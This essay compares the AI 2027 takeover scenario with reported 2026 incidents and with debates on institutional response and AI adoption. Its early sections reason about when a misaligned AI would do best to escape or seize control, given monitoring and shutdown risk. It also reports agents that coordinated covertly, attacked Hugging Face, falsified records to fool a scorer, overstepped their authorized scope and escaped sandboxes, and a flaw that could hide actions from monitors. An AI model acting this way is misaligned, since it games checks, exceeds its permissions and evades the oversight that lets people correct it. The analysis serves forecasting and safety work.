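Lifland thought Agent-4 would have the strongest case for escaping if it could not give its own goals to its successor, Agent-5. Agent-5 would then replace it and might have quite different goals, so Agent-4 would have to act before November 2027, while people could probably still switch it off. An open conflict would come more than two years earlier than in the race ending, and Agent-4 would be more likely to fail.

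AI 2027 avoids this by having Agent-4 solve, more or less at the first attempt, a problem that OpenBrain's researchers failed to solve. Lifland defended this by saying that Agent-4 probably puts at least a thousand times as much quality-adjusted thought into the problem as people did. It may also be easier for an AI to pass on goals it already has than for people to instill different ones. Both arguments are plausible, but they are little help in judging whether two months is enough. Agent-4 gains a little time by holding back some research on more capable models, but OpenBrain would probably notice if it held back much more.

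Detection could also force Agent-4 to act. In the story, the evidence against it is inconclusive, so it has a reasonable chance of surviving the committee's vote. If OpenBrain had proof, it would almost certainly shut Agent-4 down, so acting with even a 10% chance of success would be better for Agent-4 than waiting. Good monitoring might therefore bring open conflict forward to autumn 2027 but make the AI much less likely to win.

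The effect of rival AIs is less clear. In Veld's story they bring the violence forward to December 2027. Lifland thought they could also make escape less attractive, because people could use the other AIs to look for rogue ones. He suggested that if an aligned rival could show that Agent-4 was misaligned, Agent-4 might have to escape. Otherwise, Agent-4 would probably still do best by taking over its own company, and might bargain with the rival later.

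This matters because a single clear leader, as in AI 2027, now looks less likely. Lifland recalled that OpenAI seemed to be ahead when the team began writing in early 2024. By the time they published, the race had become closer, but it was too late to rewrite the scenario. He now thinks they could have foreseen the change, since OpenAI's lead came mostly from using large amounts of computing power early.

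### Whether hostility arrives on schedule

The argument about waiting assumes that the AI is already hostile when it receives this authority. In AI 2027, misalignment develops in steps. Agent-2 mostly has the goals its makers intended. Agent-3 doesn't, and it tries to look good to OpenBrain, but it does not plot against the company. Agent-4 is the first model to knowingly work against OpenBrain.

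The AI Futures Project attributes this to training that mostly rewards success at difficult tasks and can check honesty only in fairly narrow areas. A model starts out helpful and honest, but further training loosens its idea of honesty until it no longer considers a convenient half-truth a lie. It also learns to gather knowledge and influence because these help with almost any task, and eventually it pursues them for their own sake.

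That mechanism is reasonably specific, but its dates are less well supported than those for coding. Lifland told AXRP that the team worked out the progression at a whiteboard, and that misalignment was probably just the members' median view when they started. He has considered simulating how training selects among possible goals, but doubts this would be very useful because nobody has a good way to estimate how likely misalignment is at each step.

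Changing when misalignment appears would affect the danger more than it would affect the pace of research. If hostile scheming had appeared in Agent-2 in January 2027, OpenBrain would have had eight more months of warning, from a model its staff could still understand. If scheming never appeared, research could go just as fast and people might keep control. AI 2027 describes the worst combination, in which the AI becomes hostile at about the same time as it becomes too hard to check. More intensive training could plausibly cause both, but they need not happen together.

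### What AI agents did in 2026

AI 2027 forecast a fairly quiet period before 2027. In its scenario, Agent-1 lies in a few staged demonstrations, but in real use it causes nothing as extreme as the worst chatbot incidents of 2023 and 2024. The July attack on Hugging Face came from a test, not a product, but it reached another company's private data.

According to METR, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to work alone and find a hidden piece of data by a specified method, but that method could not work for an estimated 30–40% of the exercises. About 1,200 agents found ways to contact one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

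Within hours the agents had worked out how to get the right answer to any exercise. They wrongly believed that the scoring program would reject an answer obtained by the wrong method, so they spent days looking for ways to mislead it, when they could have passed by submitting the answers. On July 11 the search led about 700 of them to attack Hugging Face.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, written before the investigation, reported that the agents' motive was to steal solutions to the test. METR found that this was the main aim of only a minority. Among 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, about 60% were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, and roughly 30% were mainly trying to get solutions or records of other agents' attempts. These figures come from an AI's classification, which METR did not have time to check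 carefully.

| | Agent-4 in *AI 2027* | OpenAI's agents in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Keep growing, avoid shutdown and build a loyal successor | Pass a test |
| Main target of deception | Its human overseers | An automated scorer |
| Planning horizon | Years | Days |
| Evidence left behind | Faint signs that researchers dispute | Tens of thousands of messages and a break-in |
| How it ends | The AI controls the company and the government | Many agents stop on July 12, and Hugging Face locks out the rest on July 13 |

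The agents in July most resembled those in AI 2027 in how they treated one another. In AI 2027, individual copies of Agent-4 don't mind being shut down, but the collective tries to preserve itself and gain influence. In July, agents risked failing their own tasks to give the group information, with no obvious benefit to themselves, and some ended their runs early. Under pressure from others, one agent with a large budget left decided, "Sacrifice rational." An OpenAI researcher told METR that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could partly explain why they followed each other's instructions.

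The July agents also organized themselves earlier than the story suggests. In the story, large organizations of Agent-2 copies are still not very effective in January 2027. The real agents had coordinators that assigned work to hundreds of others, and METR thinks they reached some milestones that no agent could have reached alone. However, they never found a general way to fool the scorer, and METR could not tell how much of the coordination helped.

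Agent-4 treats rules as annoying constraints on its work, and most of the July agents behaved similarly. They often recognized that the attack was outside their task. One summed up its reasons for carrying on as "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that declined to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. METR's search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

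The agents' motives otherwise look more like Agent-3's than Agent-4's. At least 96 transcripts contained falsified records of what an agent had done, but the examples METR found were small, obvious tests meant to help deceive the scorer. Agents very rarely wrote about avoiding detection by people. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because more extensive falsification would have been harder to find. Skill at falsifying records would be much more dangerous in an agent that wanted to mislead its overseers.

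All this happened 14 months before Agent-4 begins to scheme in the story, so serious unauthorized behavior came earlier than AI 2027 predicted. Some of it came from a model that was already public, GPT-5.6 Sol, which made up about 5% of the agents. The other 95% or so were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to sell. People therefore have more warning than they get in the story, but these events don't show whether stronger models will develop lasting hostile goals.

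The problem was hard to fix even after the warning. On July 4, heavy agent activity caused an outage at OpenAI. The company investigated, erased the messages the agents had left for one another, and restarted its tests on July 7. By the next day, new agents were communicating again. In AI 2027, OpenBrain likewise patches Agent-3's bad behavior without knowing whether it has fixed the cause. METR also cites OpenAI's account that agents had used unauthorized message boards in training since May and kept breaking into the company's systems after July 13.

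Other companies have had similar problems. According to The Decoder, METR said Anthropic had reported agents escaping their test environments to cheat. The Decoder also says METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, for which Google and Meta also opened their models to testing, documented dozens more incidents across the major companies. In later internal tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. An agent can cheat or overstep its instructions without any long-term plan, so more such incidents are only weak evidence of scheming like Agent-4's.

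The July agents also had little reason to wait, because their runs would end within days and trust that took months to build was of no use to them. Agents with longer runs and lasting memories would face a choice closer to Agent-4's. If such agents behaved well, it would be hard to tell whether their goals had improved or they had found it worthwhile to wait.

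## How fast boards, governments and the public react

In *AI 2027*, people can still shut Agent-4 down in October 2027, so the outcome depends heavily on how soon they learn of the danger and how long they take to decide. By September, OpenBrain's staff can barely follow the research. The AI Futures Project compares their position to that of a board of directors, which has formal authority but relies on managers to tell it what is happening. At Agent-4's pace, a board that met every three months would have to review more than twelve years of algorithmic progress at each meeting.

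The table shows what people outside the research team learn during 2027 and what they do about it.

| Month | New information | Response |
|---|---|---|
| February | OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to security officials | The President puts off any major decision and adds security terms to a contract |
| February | China steals Agent-2 | The President orders cyberattacks and sends military and intelligence staff to guard OpenBrain |
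| May | The President's circle sees an early Agent-3 | OpenBrain's staff must get security clearances within two months |
| July | Trailing companies see that they can't compete | They call for immediate regulation, but the President already backs OpenBrain |
| August | Officials realize that AIs now dominate AI research | They plan for seizing rivals' datacenters, striking Chinese ones and handling a rogue AI |
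| October | A whistleblower leaks the memo about Agent-4 | Congress issues subpoenas, foreign leaders demand a pause, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee |

At the February briefing, officials are interested in Agent-2 mainly as a cyberweapon, and AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. A staffer writes a memo with options ranging from business as usual to nationalizing OpenBrain. The President decides to wait after his advisers from the tech industry say nationalization would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs".

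The contingency plans come six months later. By the story's multipliers, OpenBrain makes about three years of algorithmic progress between the start of February and the end of July, and another six years' worth in August and September, before the public has heard of Agent-4.

### Late news or late decisions

On one reading of this calendar, institutions react quickly once they know something, but they find out too late, and by then the race with China limits what they can do. This describes Congress, the public and America's allies fairly well. They first hear of Agent-4 in October, and within the month Congress has issued subpoenas and European leaders are holding summits to demand a pause, joined by India, Israel, Russia and China. The Oversight Committee can plausibly start that quickly because the White House only has to expand an existing contract.

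Security measures partly explain why the news comes so late. When OpenBrain's staff need clearances in May, the company sidelines or fires some who sympathize with AI safety because it fears they might become whistleblowers. The rules that protect its secrets from China therefore also remove some of the people most likely to warn the public.

The White House is a different case because a few dozen officials know about Agent-2 from the start of the year. The President reacts to the theft within weeks, presumably because governments have long experience with foreign spies, but he has no comparable experience with research that speeds itself up. Officials can dismiss AI as the equivalent of good personal assistants while it only doubles or triples the pace of research, and by the time the change is obvious, AI is speeding research up 25-fold. Earlier disclosure would have helped Congress but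 would not necessarily have made the President act.

In AI 2027, fear of China makes it harder for the committee to stop in October, but doesn't rule it out. The committee hears that America would lose its lead if it slowed down, unless the government attacked the Chinese project or negotiated a last-minute treaty. But the committee splits 6–4 in both endings, so two members of the majority could reverse the decision by changing their minds.

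Clymer's story gives institutions much less to react to, because the first unmistakable sign of danger is the release of the pathogens. Governments do act before that, when U3 uses fabricated intelligence to lead the United States and China into a war. Quicker decisions would not have helped them, and might have started the war sooner.

### What players decide in exercises

The AI Futures Project says its roughly 25 tabletop exercises forced its members to be much more concrete than usual, which gave them a better sense of the strategic choices companies and governments would face. Exercises are good for this because players often think of moves a lone author would miss. But they are a poor way to measure speed, because a player who announces a new policy doesn't have to draft it, get lawyers to approve it or persuade a committee to pay for it.

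*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), published by the policy research organization RAND, gives a fuller account of similar exercises. It describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, held over two months from spring 2025. In each two-hour session, ten or more people played the senior officials who advise the President on national security. The players included current and former officials as well as analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

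In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the government has traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controls, which are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have started taking over factories.

In every run, the players spent much of the first half discussing who was behind the attack, because the best responses to China and to a rogue AI were incompatible. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to act before China could move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks and stop it spreading. A government that acted quickly and wrongly blamed China could alienate the country whose help it needed most.

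The players found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible for the attack, such as isolating suspect datacenters and strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure. But they thought the United States had no plan for such an attack and little ability to shut down particular systems. They also noted that most AI experts work in the private sector, and that the government would need information from the owners of the affected networks.

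RAND's designers chose the one-week gap, so it does not show how long an investigation would take. The exercise is more useful for showing that the players' decision depended on identifying the attacker. OpenBrain's committee faces a similar problem in the race ending. It never gets proof that Agent-4 is working against the company, so China remains the main enemy and the reason to keep racing. RAND's players saw China as a potential partner if terrorists or a rogue AI were to blame. The fictional AI in RAND's exercise had also already killed people, whereas Agent-4 has not visibly harmed anyone.

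RAND has since run many more of these exercises. Girven, who wrote about the program for RAND, counted 52 sessions across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of play. He asked whether institutions can learn faster than the technologies they build. A single two-hour game can't show that, but repeated games might show whether officials get better at recognizing the problem.

European officials have also taken part in table-top exercises, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France and described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). In each exercise, fifteen to twenty senior officials played a cabinet facing criminals who had exploited a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. The report came out ten days before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. By contrast, the European leaders in *AI 2027* seem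 to have been caught unprepared in October 2027.

### The incidents of 2026, in days

The attack on Hugging Face began on July 11, 2026, and the company disclosed it on July 16. On July 20 OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. Identifying the attacker took nine days, not much longer than in RAND's scenario, but OpenAI was identifying its own agents. A government without access to OpenAI's records would presumably have needed more time.

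The authorities took much longer to learn of a second incident, which involved a Medicare portal. The access took place on June 18, the government learned of it 84 days later, on September 10, and a hearing followed on October 6. Some of those 84 days may have passed before anyone noticed the access, so they don't necessarily measure how long anyone knew about it without reporting it.

The last column of the table shows how much algorithmic progress OpenBrain would make in the same number of days at its September 2027 multiplier of 50.

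| Interval in 2026 | Days | Progress at a multiplier of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack begins, to its disclosure | 5 | 8 months |
| Attack begins, to OpenAI identifying its agents | 9 | 15 months |
| Attack begins, to OpenAI announcing a training pause (August 18) | 38 | 5 years |
| Attack begins, to independent reports (August 26) | 46 | 6 years |
| Medicare access, to the government learning of it | 84 | 11.5 years |
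| Medicare access, to a hearing | 110 | 15 years |

These delays are normal for a government or a large company, and six weeks is quick for an independent investigation. But if an 84-day delay had begun when Agent-4 arrived at the start of September 2027, the government would have heard about it in late November, after OpenBrain had started using Agent-5.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since July and has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity linked to its agents. Because the review covers past activity, some of those organizations probably learned of incidents weeks or months after they happened.

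OpenAI moved faster when the problem was inside its own systems. On September 20 a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error, and within five days the company said it would pause training of its most capable models. It resumed training on October 1 but did not announce this until October 23.

OpenAI used the pause to move training into offline environments and have its strongest models attack the boundaries. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that these models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet, and channels between supposedly isolated tasks. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research, in a separate review, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the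 two groups had not verified this.

This is a better response than OpenBrain's, since the company stopped and found real weaknesses. But the pause sacrificed little progress. A week without training in 2026 means losing perhaps two or three weeks of progress at the human pace, whereas in the story's September 2027 it would mean losing about a year. A company that pauses readily now might be much less willing to do so during a fast takeoff, when stopping would matter most.

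### What insiders asked for

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's employees affect a government decision only once, when they protest against a plan to replace the CEO and the White House backs down. In the real world, over 1,100 scientists and senior staff of AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 that called on Washington to support international efforts to "deliberately pace" the most advanced AI, according to Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*. IFP, a Washington think tank, later put the number at more than 1,300.

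The closest real counterpart to the story's whistleblower is Jacob Coxon, who publicly resigned from Anthropic. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* dates his announcement to September 8 and reports that he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". He gave a general warning, whereas the memo in *AI 2027* contains evidence about a particular model, so his warning was probably easier for officials to put aside.

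On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. That went further than any leader does in AI 2027, where OpenBrain's leaders ask why they should stop when they are winning. Amodei proposed outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies and cooperation between countries, and committed Anthropic to the first. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match that commitment. But OpenAI was training its most capable models again less than three weeks after Amodei's call, so the two executives' statements are better evidence of concern than of a slowdown.

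### Washington's response

President Trump first responded much like the fictional President. Democracy Now! reported that when he was asked in late July about the Hugging Face attack and calls for regulation, he said, "I don't want to restrict them from doing great work." His reason was that America might come second to China.

On September 29, 71 days after OpenAI identified its agents, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities, set up internal teams to do so, work with outside auditors and create an independent committee to oversee the teams. Trump called the accord morally binding, but he vowed never to "stifle" AI and had said a few days earlier that America would not slow down.

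The next day an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so it is poor evidence of how fast the government reacts to such an attack.

A new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, followed within a week. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) covered its announcement on October 4. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reported that by mid-October the task force had met, adopted a charter and asked the President's science advisers to study three kinds of risk, including the control of AI models. RedState is a partisan, pro-administration site, but these are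 routine facts.

The task force has 120 days to report. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says the task force's charter proposes examining whether companies should be legally required to tell the government about breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around safeguards. Such a requirement might have shortened the delay in the Medicare case. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the task force had no durable strategy backed by Congress.

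The companies have since met government representatives to discuss the next steps under the accord. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026) reports that they promised to have their internal teams and outside auditors in place by the end of the year. They want the independent committee to meet by January 31, 2027, 124 days after the signing. At OpenBrain's pace in September 2027 in the AI 2027 scenario, about 17 years of algorithmic progress would happen in 124 days.

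The real responses are still ahead of the fictional ones. If the task force's 120 days started with the announcement, its report is due around the start of February 2027, the month when the story's President reads a staffer's memo and decides to wait. The independent committee should also exist more than eight months before OpenBrain gets its Oversight Committee. However, the real committee will judge whether companies are keeping a voluntary promise, while the fictional one helps manage the company and can vote to stop using a model.

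### Congress and a city council

In *AI 2027*, Congress becomes a serious opponent of AI only in October 2027. Some real members of Congress were worried much earlier. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reports that lawmakers at a House hearing in June 2025 asked about superintelligence, automated AI research and the chance that a country could lose control of its own systems. One was working on a bill to require that AGI be aligned with human values. At the same time, Congress seemed ready to bar states from regulating AI for ten years.

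Concern kept growing but led to little legislation. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an account on Rep. Min's website, describes an April 2026 subcommittee discussion that turned to existential fears. In September Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who helped invent modern AI, told members of Congress that they had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to act. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 arrives almost exactly a year after that warning. But NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026) reports that the House was leaving for its election recess and that substantive regulation had stalled in the Senate.

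Common Dreams quoted Paul Williams of the Center for Public Enterprise, who noted in September that the Senate committee responsible for technology had scheduled no AI hearings for the next four months. A Senate subcommittee that covers disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census held one instead on September 30, 81 days after the Hugging Face attack began.

Kokotajlo told US senators that AI now writes nearly all the code and that engineers act more like managers of AIs, according to a Turkish news report, *ABD Senatosunda uzmanlar, süper zeka yarışının tehlikelerine karşı uyardı*. *AI 2027* describes OpenBrain in much the same way in January 2027. Chris Painter of METR told the senators that AI agents could finish tasks that would take experts days, and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research said current tools couldn't reliably track what models were thinking.

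New York's city council came closest to the story's subpoenas when it heard senior staff of four AI companies under oath on October 5. Coxon also testified, 27 days after he resigned. Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own’* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to come only after the council threatened to subpoena them, while SpaceXAI stayed away even after receiving a subpoena. None of the four companies that testified could put a number on the risk of a catastrophe. A city council has far less power than Congress, but the episode suggests that officials may be able to demand answers much sooner than they can get them.

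### Dislike and priority

In *AI 2027*, public opinion turns against AI well before the public has any influence. In late 2026, 10,000 people protest in Washington. By July 2027, 25% of Americans approve of OpenBrain, 60% disapprove and the rest are unsure. After the leak in October, 20% name AI as the country's most important problem, up from 5% in April.

Actual public opinion was already hostile to AI in 2026, as far as answers to different questions can be compared. In May, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reported Gallup's finding that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI datacenter near them, including 48% who strongly opposed it. In October, 64% told the AP-NORC polling center that AI was developing too fast, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026).

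Yet most of these people seem to have cared more about other things. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports a Gallup poll from late October in which the economy, healthcare and the Iran war were voters' top priorities. Politicians can usually ignore a widespread opinion if few people base their vote on it. The story's figures follow the same pattern until October 2027, when the leak, with some help from Chinese and Russian propaganda bots, turns general suspicion into a political priority.

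Even then, public opinion doesn't decide what happens. The backlash is the same in both endings, but the committee votes to slow down in only one. In November of the race ending, most Americans support talks with China, but the President refuses them. A jump from 5% to 20% may therefore be plausible but still come too late to change the outcome.

### Too passive or too competent

Events in 2026 partly support the criticism that *AI 2027* makes institutions too passive. Officials discussed loss of control more than two years before Congress becomes alarmed in the story. Companies paused training, and the President set up a task force after incidents that killed no one. The story's officials have less reason to worry in 2026, though, because *AI 2027* forecasts a quiet year.

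Washington and Beijing are also in closer contact than in the story, where China's overtures in August 2027 lead nowhere. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. IFP wants them to use the talks to prepare ways to verify an agreement. If the reporting channel worked, fear of China would be a weaker reason to reject a pause, although Trump still gives it as a reason to avoid restrictions.

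The opposite criticism is that AI 2027 makes institutions too competent. In August 2027, officials and OpenBrain agree on an emergency shutdown system for datacenters, a capability that RAND's players thought the government largely lacked. In October, within weeks of the leak, the White House gets a share in running OpenBrain. In the slowdown ending, the government takes over the computing power of five more companies in about a month. By comparison, the real accord gives its committee four months to hold a first meeting.

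I find both criticisms partly right, because one concerns attention and the other the power to act.

Real institutions noticed the problem earlier than those in the story, but their responses so far have been weaker. None of the federal steps described here requires a company to slow down or gives an official the authority to switch off a model. Early attention could still make a large difference if governments use the extra months to get those powers. Otherwise, they could reach autumn 2027 knowing more than the governments in the story but no more able to act.

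The comparison also depends on the pace of research. At the 2026 pace, a delay of two or three months is awkward but tolerable, and institutions can learn from one incident before a worse one happens. Even the story's unusually quick government would struggle at a multiplier of 50, because about a year of algorithmic progress would occur during each week of debate in the Oversight Committee.

### When officials read the forecast

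The people whose reactions *AI 2027* predicts can also read it. The AI Futures Project wanted to predict accurately and also hoped to start "a broad conversation about where we're headed" and how to reach a better future. Kokotajlo has since warned senators and New York's city council in person, and CBS News cited the project's estimate that superintelligence could arrive within one to ten years.

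It is hard to say how much these forecasts have influenced officials. The House hearing of June 2025 came less than three months after *AI 2027* appeared, but the timing alone doesn't show that the story caused it. Lawmakers had other reasons to worry. One of them cited an experiment at the hearing in which Anthropic's Claude blackmailed its developers. The attack on Hugging Face would probably have alarmed officials even if they had read no forecasts.

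The forecast will be harder to judge if it leads governments to slow AI down. The predicted dates would then pass without the predicted events, even if the authors were right about what would otherwise have happened. The authors could also cite government action to excuse an ordinary mistake. The fairest check is to look at the steps in the forecast that policy has barely affected so far, such as how much AI speeds up research at a given level of computing power, and to judge the predictions about governments separately.

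The story could also have the opposite effect. A reader who doubts the danger from misaligned AI may remember mainly that a Chinese company was two months behind and that the winner gained a decisive military advantage, and take the story as an argument for going faster.

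## The objection from slow adoption and physical production

Hospitals, banks and factories, like governments, are slow institutions that could delay a takeover. They usually need years to put a new technology to work, and many critics expect AI to take them just as long. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), two Princeton computer scientists, make the best-known case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published about two weeks after *AI 2027*. They expect the economic and social effects of AI to take decades.

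"AI as Normal Technology" counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. The paper uses the phrase as a description of current AI, a prediction for the foreseeable future, and advice on how to treat it.

### Four stages from laboratory to daily life

*AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes four stages that forecasts of rapid change often conflate. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using the products, and organizations eventually rebuild their work around them. The table follows Narayanan's slides on the essay for a World Bank conference.

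| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Innovation | A code editor with AI | Studies of how much it helps users | Making a capable model reliable |
| Adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning to use it, and safety |
| Diffusion | Products tailored to each person | Economic statistics | Changing organizations, laws and norms |

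Success at one stage doesn't guarantee success at the next. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but practicing law doesn't consist of answering exam questions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the easier a skill is to test, the less it tends to resemble real professional work, so test scores exaggerate how useful AI has become.

The later stages also slow the earlier ones. In *Lab vs. Life*, a Second Thoughts piece that goes through the essay's premises, Newman compares the chess program AlphaZero with Waymo's self-driving cars. AlphaZero became better than any human after playing against itself for three hours. Waymo's technology has been in development for 20 years because each version has to drive on real roads before engineers know what to fix in the next. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much valuable work to be more like driving than chess. Companies keep some of the necessary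 knowledge secret and never write down much of the rest, so an AI would have to learn it on the job.

Adoption is slowest where mistakes do the most harm. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit another crime. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. Buyers have reason to be careful. For example, the health-software company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

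Reorganizing an institution can take even longer. American air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century technology, although everyone involved can see the harm the delay causes.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people will have time to stay in control, because AI does good or harm only when someone deploys it, which gives employers, regulators and customers many chances to intervene. They expect more and more human jobs to consist of instructing and supervising AIs, mainly because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. This part of the forecast is also a recommendation, since, as Newman points out, it holds only if people resist the temptation to remove human supervision.

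### Cautious hospitals and impatient doctors

In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Alexander and his colleagues reply that the boldest adopters will set the pace of adoption. A hospital that wants a sepsis tool has to hold meetings, sign contracts and train its staff, but a doctor can open ChatGPT without asking anyone. They cite one study in which 76% of doctors used it for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. A language model needs little new machinery because it can fit into a job much as a paralegal does.

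Bad behavior doesn't necessarily put users off either. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and produced abuse for hours. The company took it down briefly, and people went back to asking it questions once it was restored.

Narayanan and Kapoor dispute what the adoption figures measure. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but the uses included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. These results don't suggest that doctors let AI make decisions for them.

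The newsletter also separates deployment, which gives people access to a capability, from diffusion, which depends on how much they use it and for what. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but a year later it apparently had only 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models, which reason before they answer, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. Although 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

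On self-driving cars, the AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours. If people need so little practice, Waymo's two decades of development may mostly reflect how much data current AIs need, which research could reduce. The comparison is a little unfair to Waymo, since teenagers start with some sixteen years' experience of moving objects and other people, but it shows that twenty years is not a fixed minimum.

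### Adoption inside one company

Most of this dispute doesn't affect when superintelligence arrives in *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project says the adopters that matter most to its story are AI companies, the government and the military. Of these, only the companies affect the pace of research. They are good at using AI, face little regulation of their research, and don't need a hospital or bank to approve a new model before they use it. If the rest of the economy ignored AI until 2035, Agent-3 could still start work in March 2027, as long as OpenBrain could pay for its chips.

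Narayanan and Kapoor's more relevant claim is that research inside one company cannot stay ahead of adoption for long. They write in AI as Normal Technology that the outside obstacles to powerful AI systems "cannot be overcome by improving their technical design". On this view, an AI needs experience of real workplaces to become generally capable, so developers have to wait until people have used one model before they can build the next.

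That would slow the story considerably. OpenBrain develops three new models in ten months, going from Agent-2 to Agent-5. If each one first needed six months of outside experience, the sequence would take at least eighteen months. If each needed two years, it would take at least six years.

Waiting for real-world feedback seems least necessary for coding, where a datacenter can run a program and check the result within minutes. It is more likely to be necessary for medicine, business or war. Slow feedback could therefore leave OpenBrain with an AI that is excellent at AI research but knows much less about the world it is supposed to take over.

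In November 2025 the two camps published their points of agreement in Asterisk, in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Some of them had met at a workshop that July to look for strongly held disagreements about the near future, but found none. They defined "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as top humans. They agreed that AI will be a normal technology that spreads gradually until strong AGI exists. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that their view would have failed if someone built and deployed strong AGI within ten years.

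Both sides also thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though *AI 2027*'s team agreed "only barely". They all opposed giving current AIs control of critical systems and considered a secret intelligence explosion dangerous.

The statement says that research will speed up before strong AGI, but "not dramatically so", which is hard to reconcile with *AI 2027*. In the story, OpenBrain's algorithmic research is already ten times faster in June 2027, two months before its AI matches the best human researchers. A footnote adds that *AI 2027*'s team expects AI to stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI, which reduces the inconsistency but does not fully remove it.

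This agreement also means that some popular evidence, such as record benchmark scores and failed flight bookings, doesn't help in choosing between the two views. Both sides thought AI might beat most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, including ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. They also thought that at the end of 2029 AI might still be unreliable at errands like booking a flight. How much AI speeds up research inside the company developing it is a much better test.

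### Money and official users

Slow adoption could still leave the research short of money. OpenBrain spends more on computing than it earns, so weak sales would leave it with fewer chips. The AI Futures Project observed in 2025 that users' willingness to pay for AI was growing unusually fast by historical standards.

A commenter on Second Thoughts argued that such revenue growth should count for much more than anecdotes about businesses struggling to integrate AI. That seems right for the question of who pays for the chips. Revenue growth is weaker evidence that customers have changed how they work, because a firm can spend heavily on AI long before it benefits much.

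In AI 2027, government adoption matters mostly after superintelligence arrives, when Agent-5 gains influence over the US government by advising officials. The AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 51% of government employees said they used AI daily or several times a week. It also notes that the Defense Department signed $800 million of contracts with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in mid-2025, over a year before the equivalent contracts in the scenario.

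After signing a contract, armed forces could easily take years to test new weapons and train people to use them. Officials can start using AI advice sooner, since they need only an account and a reason to trust the answers. Agent-5 could therefore gain political influence on roughly the schedule in AI 2027 even if its military role came much later.

### Counting users, hours and results

AI adoption looks fast or slow depending on whether a survey counts users or hours of use. Generative AI reached 40% of American adults within two years of its first mass-market product, while personal computers had reached only 20% after three. This supports the AI Futures Project's view that AI may be the fastest-spreading technology ever. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a PC cost far more than access to a chatbot, and that the comparison ignores how many hours people spend using each.

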